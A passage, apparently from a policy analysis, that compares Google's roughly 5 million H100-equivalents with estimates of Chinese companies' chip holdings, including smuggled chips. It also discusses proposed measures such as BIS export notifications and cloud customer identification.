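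Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times the top of Epoch AI's smuggling range. Even on the highest estimate, Chinese companies' combined holdings, including smuggled chips, would be smaller than Google's.

These estimates are much less useful for choosing between specific measures, such as licences for all of South-east Asia or more inspections of server makers' customers. That choice depends on how many chips take each route, and the ranges for individual routes are wider still. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership, which would give officials a list of chips to check against what inspectors find. ChinaTalk recommends that cloud companies identify their customers, which would help officials measure remote use, the largest and one of the least certain items in ChinaTalk's total.
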